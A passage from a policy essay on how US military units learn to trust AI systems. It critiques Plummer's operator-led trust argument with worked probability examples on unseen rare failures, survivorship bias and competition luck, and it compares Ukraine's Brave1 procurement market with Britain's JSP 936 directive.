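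Much of the present delay has other causes. According to War on the Rocks, approval to put software on a military network can take 12 to 18 months, and getting an engineer a security clearance takes most of a year. Shortening these waits would save more time than cutting a month of tests with crews, and operators would lose less knowledge of the system.

### Can units learn whom to trust by using it?

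*Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted* (Plummer, 2025) is a more ambitious challenge to long testing. Plummer, a former Army officer and Pentagon official, argues that operators should define what counts as trustworthy AI. The argument has five steps, and the fourth is implicit.

1. Whoever defines trustworthiness determines what the Pentagon pays for.
2. Engineers would pay for technical assurance, and lawyers and policy officials for explanations and accountability. Neither guarantees that a system will be useful in combat.
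3. Operators find out whether a system is useful by trying it in exercises and deployments, where networks fail and people are overloaded.
4. Operators who have used a system this way know better when to rely on it than people who have only tested it in a laboratory.
5. The Pentagon should therefore give units money and freedom to adapt systems with their makers, and should advance only programs in which operators have shown confidence.

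The first three steps are largely right. Patriot shows how a program can pass its own reviews and still leave crews unprepared, and soldiers at Picatinny raised practical worries about batteries and weight that a software test would miss. Plummer also offers good questions for judging a system, such as whether it adds to the operator's mental load and whether it fails gracefully. The fourth step is weak because what a unit learns from use depends on which failures it happens to see.

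If a failure occurs once in 1,000 uses, a unit that uses the system 500 times has about a 61 percent chance of never seeing it. Members of a unit that never sees it will reasonably conclude that the system is safe. Forty such units would together use the system 20,000 times and see the failure about 20 times. That is more use than most test programs could fund, so rapid fielding could in principle reveal rare failures better than long testing does, but only if someone combines the units' records, and some of the 20 failures may have killed people by then.

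Those records often don't exist. Anderson and Mun (2021), in *Technology Trust*, identify two main obstacles to adopting risky technology. Data on users' experience is "lost or uncollected", and users refuse new systems they do not already trust. In informal interviews with a small group of service members and veterans, a technology's reputation within the team mattered as much as personal experience. A reputation can spread quickly without any figures to support it, while a useful warning may not spread at all, as happened with Patriot's false tracks in Jordan. Anderson and Mun suggest a trust score that would substitute for experience and help collect data on it. A single score would hide differences between conditions, but the records needed to calculate it would be valuable.

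Even complete records can mislead if they come only from units that kept the system. Suppose 100 units each try a system ten times, the system fails 10 percent of the time, and any unit that sees two or more failures stops using it.

| Failures in ten uses | Units, on average | What the unit does | Failure rate it has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | Keeps the system | 0% |
| One | 39 | Keeps the system | 10% |
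| Two or more | 26 | Gives it up | 23% on average |

The 74 units that keep the system have seen it fail about 5 percent of the time, half the true rate, and will tend to overtrust it. The other 26 have seen it fail at more than twice the true rate and will tend to undertrust it. All of them used the same system and drew sensible conclusions from their own experience. A program office that counted adoption would report that three-quarters of units had confidence in the system.

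Competitions create a similar problem. If 20 companies enter drones that all succeed 90 percent of the time, and each drone makes 30 attempts, there is a 58 percent chance that at least one will have a perfect score. That score would be luck, but the soldiers who receive the drone will hear that it never failed. The winner should therefore face a new set of trials before anyone tells crews how reliable it is. This matters for contests, such as the vehicle software competition, that promise to move top performers straight to contracts for large-scale fielding.

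These problems weaken Plummer's last step but don't defeat it. Giving units money to try systems is a good way to discover unexpected conditions and useful changes. Making operators' confidence a condition for advancing a program is riskier, because a manufacturer could meet it by persuading operators. Plummer would weigh operators' assessments alongside operational testing and cybersecurity, which limits the danger. A better condition would be that operators can predict the system's errors and catch enough of them. Units could help establish this if they entered every trial, including trials of systems they later gave up, in a common record that independent analysts checked.

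### Ukraine and Britain

Ukraine is the usual example of learning through use. The venture capital firm a16z credits the country's wartime turn to commercial suppliers with getting new products to the battlefield quickly, though the firm invests in defense companies and so has an interest in that conclusion. Ukrainian drone units can also earn points for strikes confirmed on video and spend them on equipment in an online market run by Brave1, the government's defense technology cluster. This lets units choose their equipment and helps manufacturers learn quickly what sells.

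This loop between operations and acquisition is short and powerful, but as a way to calibrate trust it has the faults just described. Units earn points for confirmed hits, which gives them no reason to report misses or strikes on the wrong target. Sales show which products units prefer, but not how often those products fail in each set of conditions. Ukraine's circumstances also justify more risk than most American units face in peacetime, because every week without a working drone means more deaths at the front. An American force could copy the direct link to manufacturers and require units to report every use.

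Britain has put more emphasis on responsibility within the defense ministry. JSP 936, its November 2024 directive on dependable military AI, covers a system's whole life. It requires defense organizations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI, which gives testers and crews a named person to take problems to. The June 2026 American memorandum holds commanders and agency heads accountable in general terms but names no single owner for assurance. The British officers would still need money for retests and courses, and the authority to delay an update until crews had taken them.
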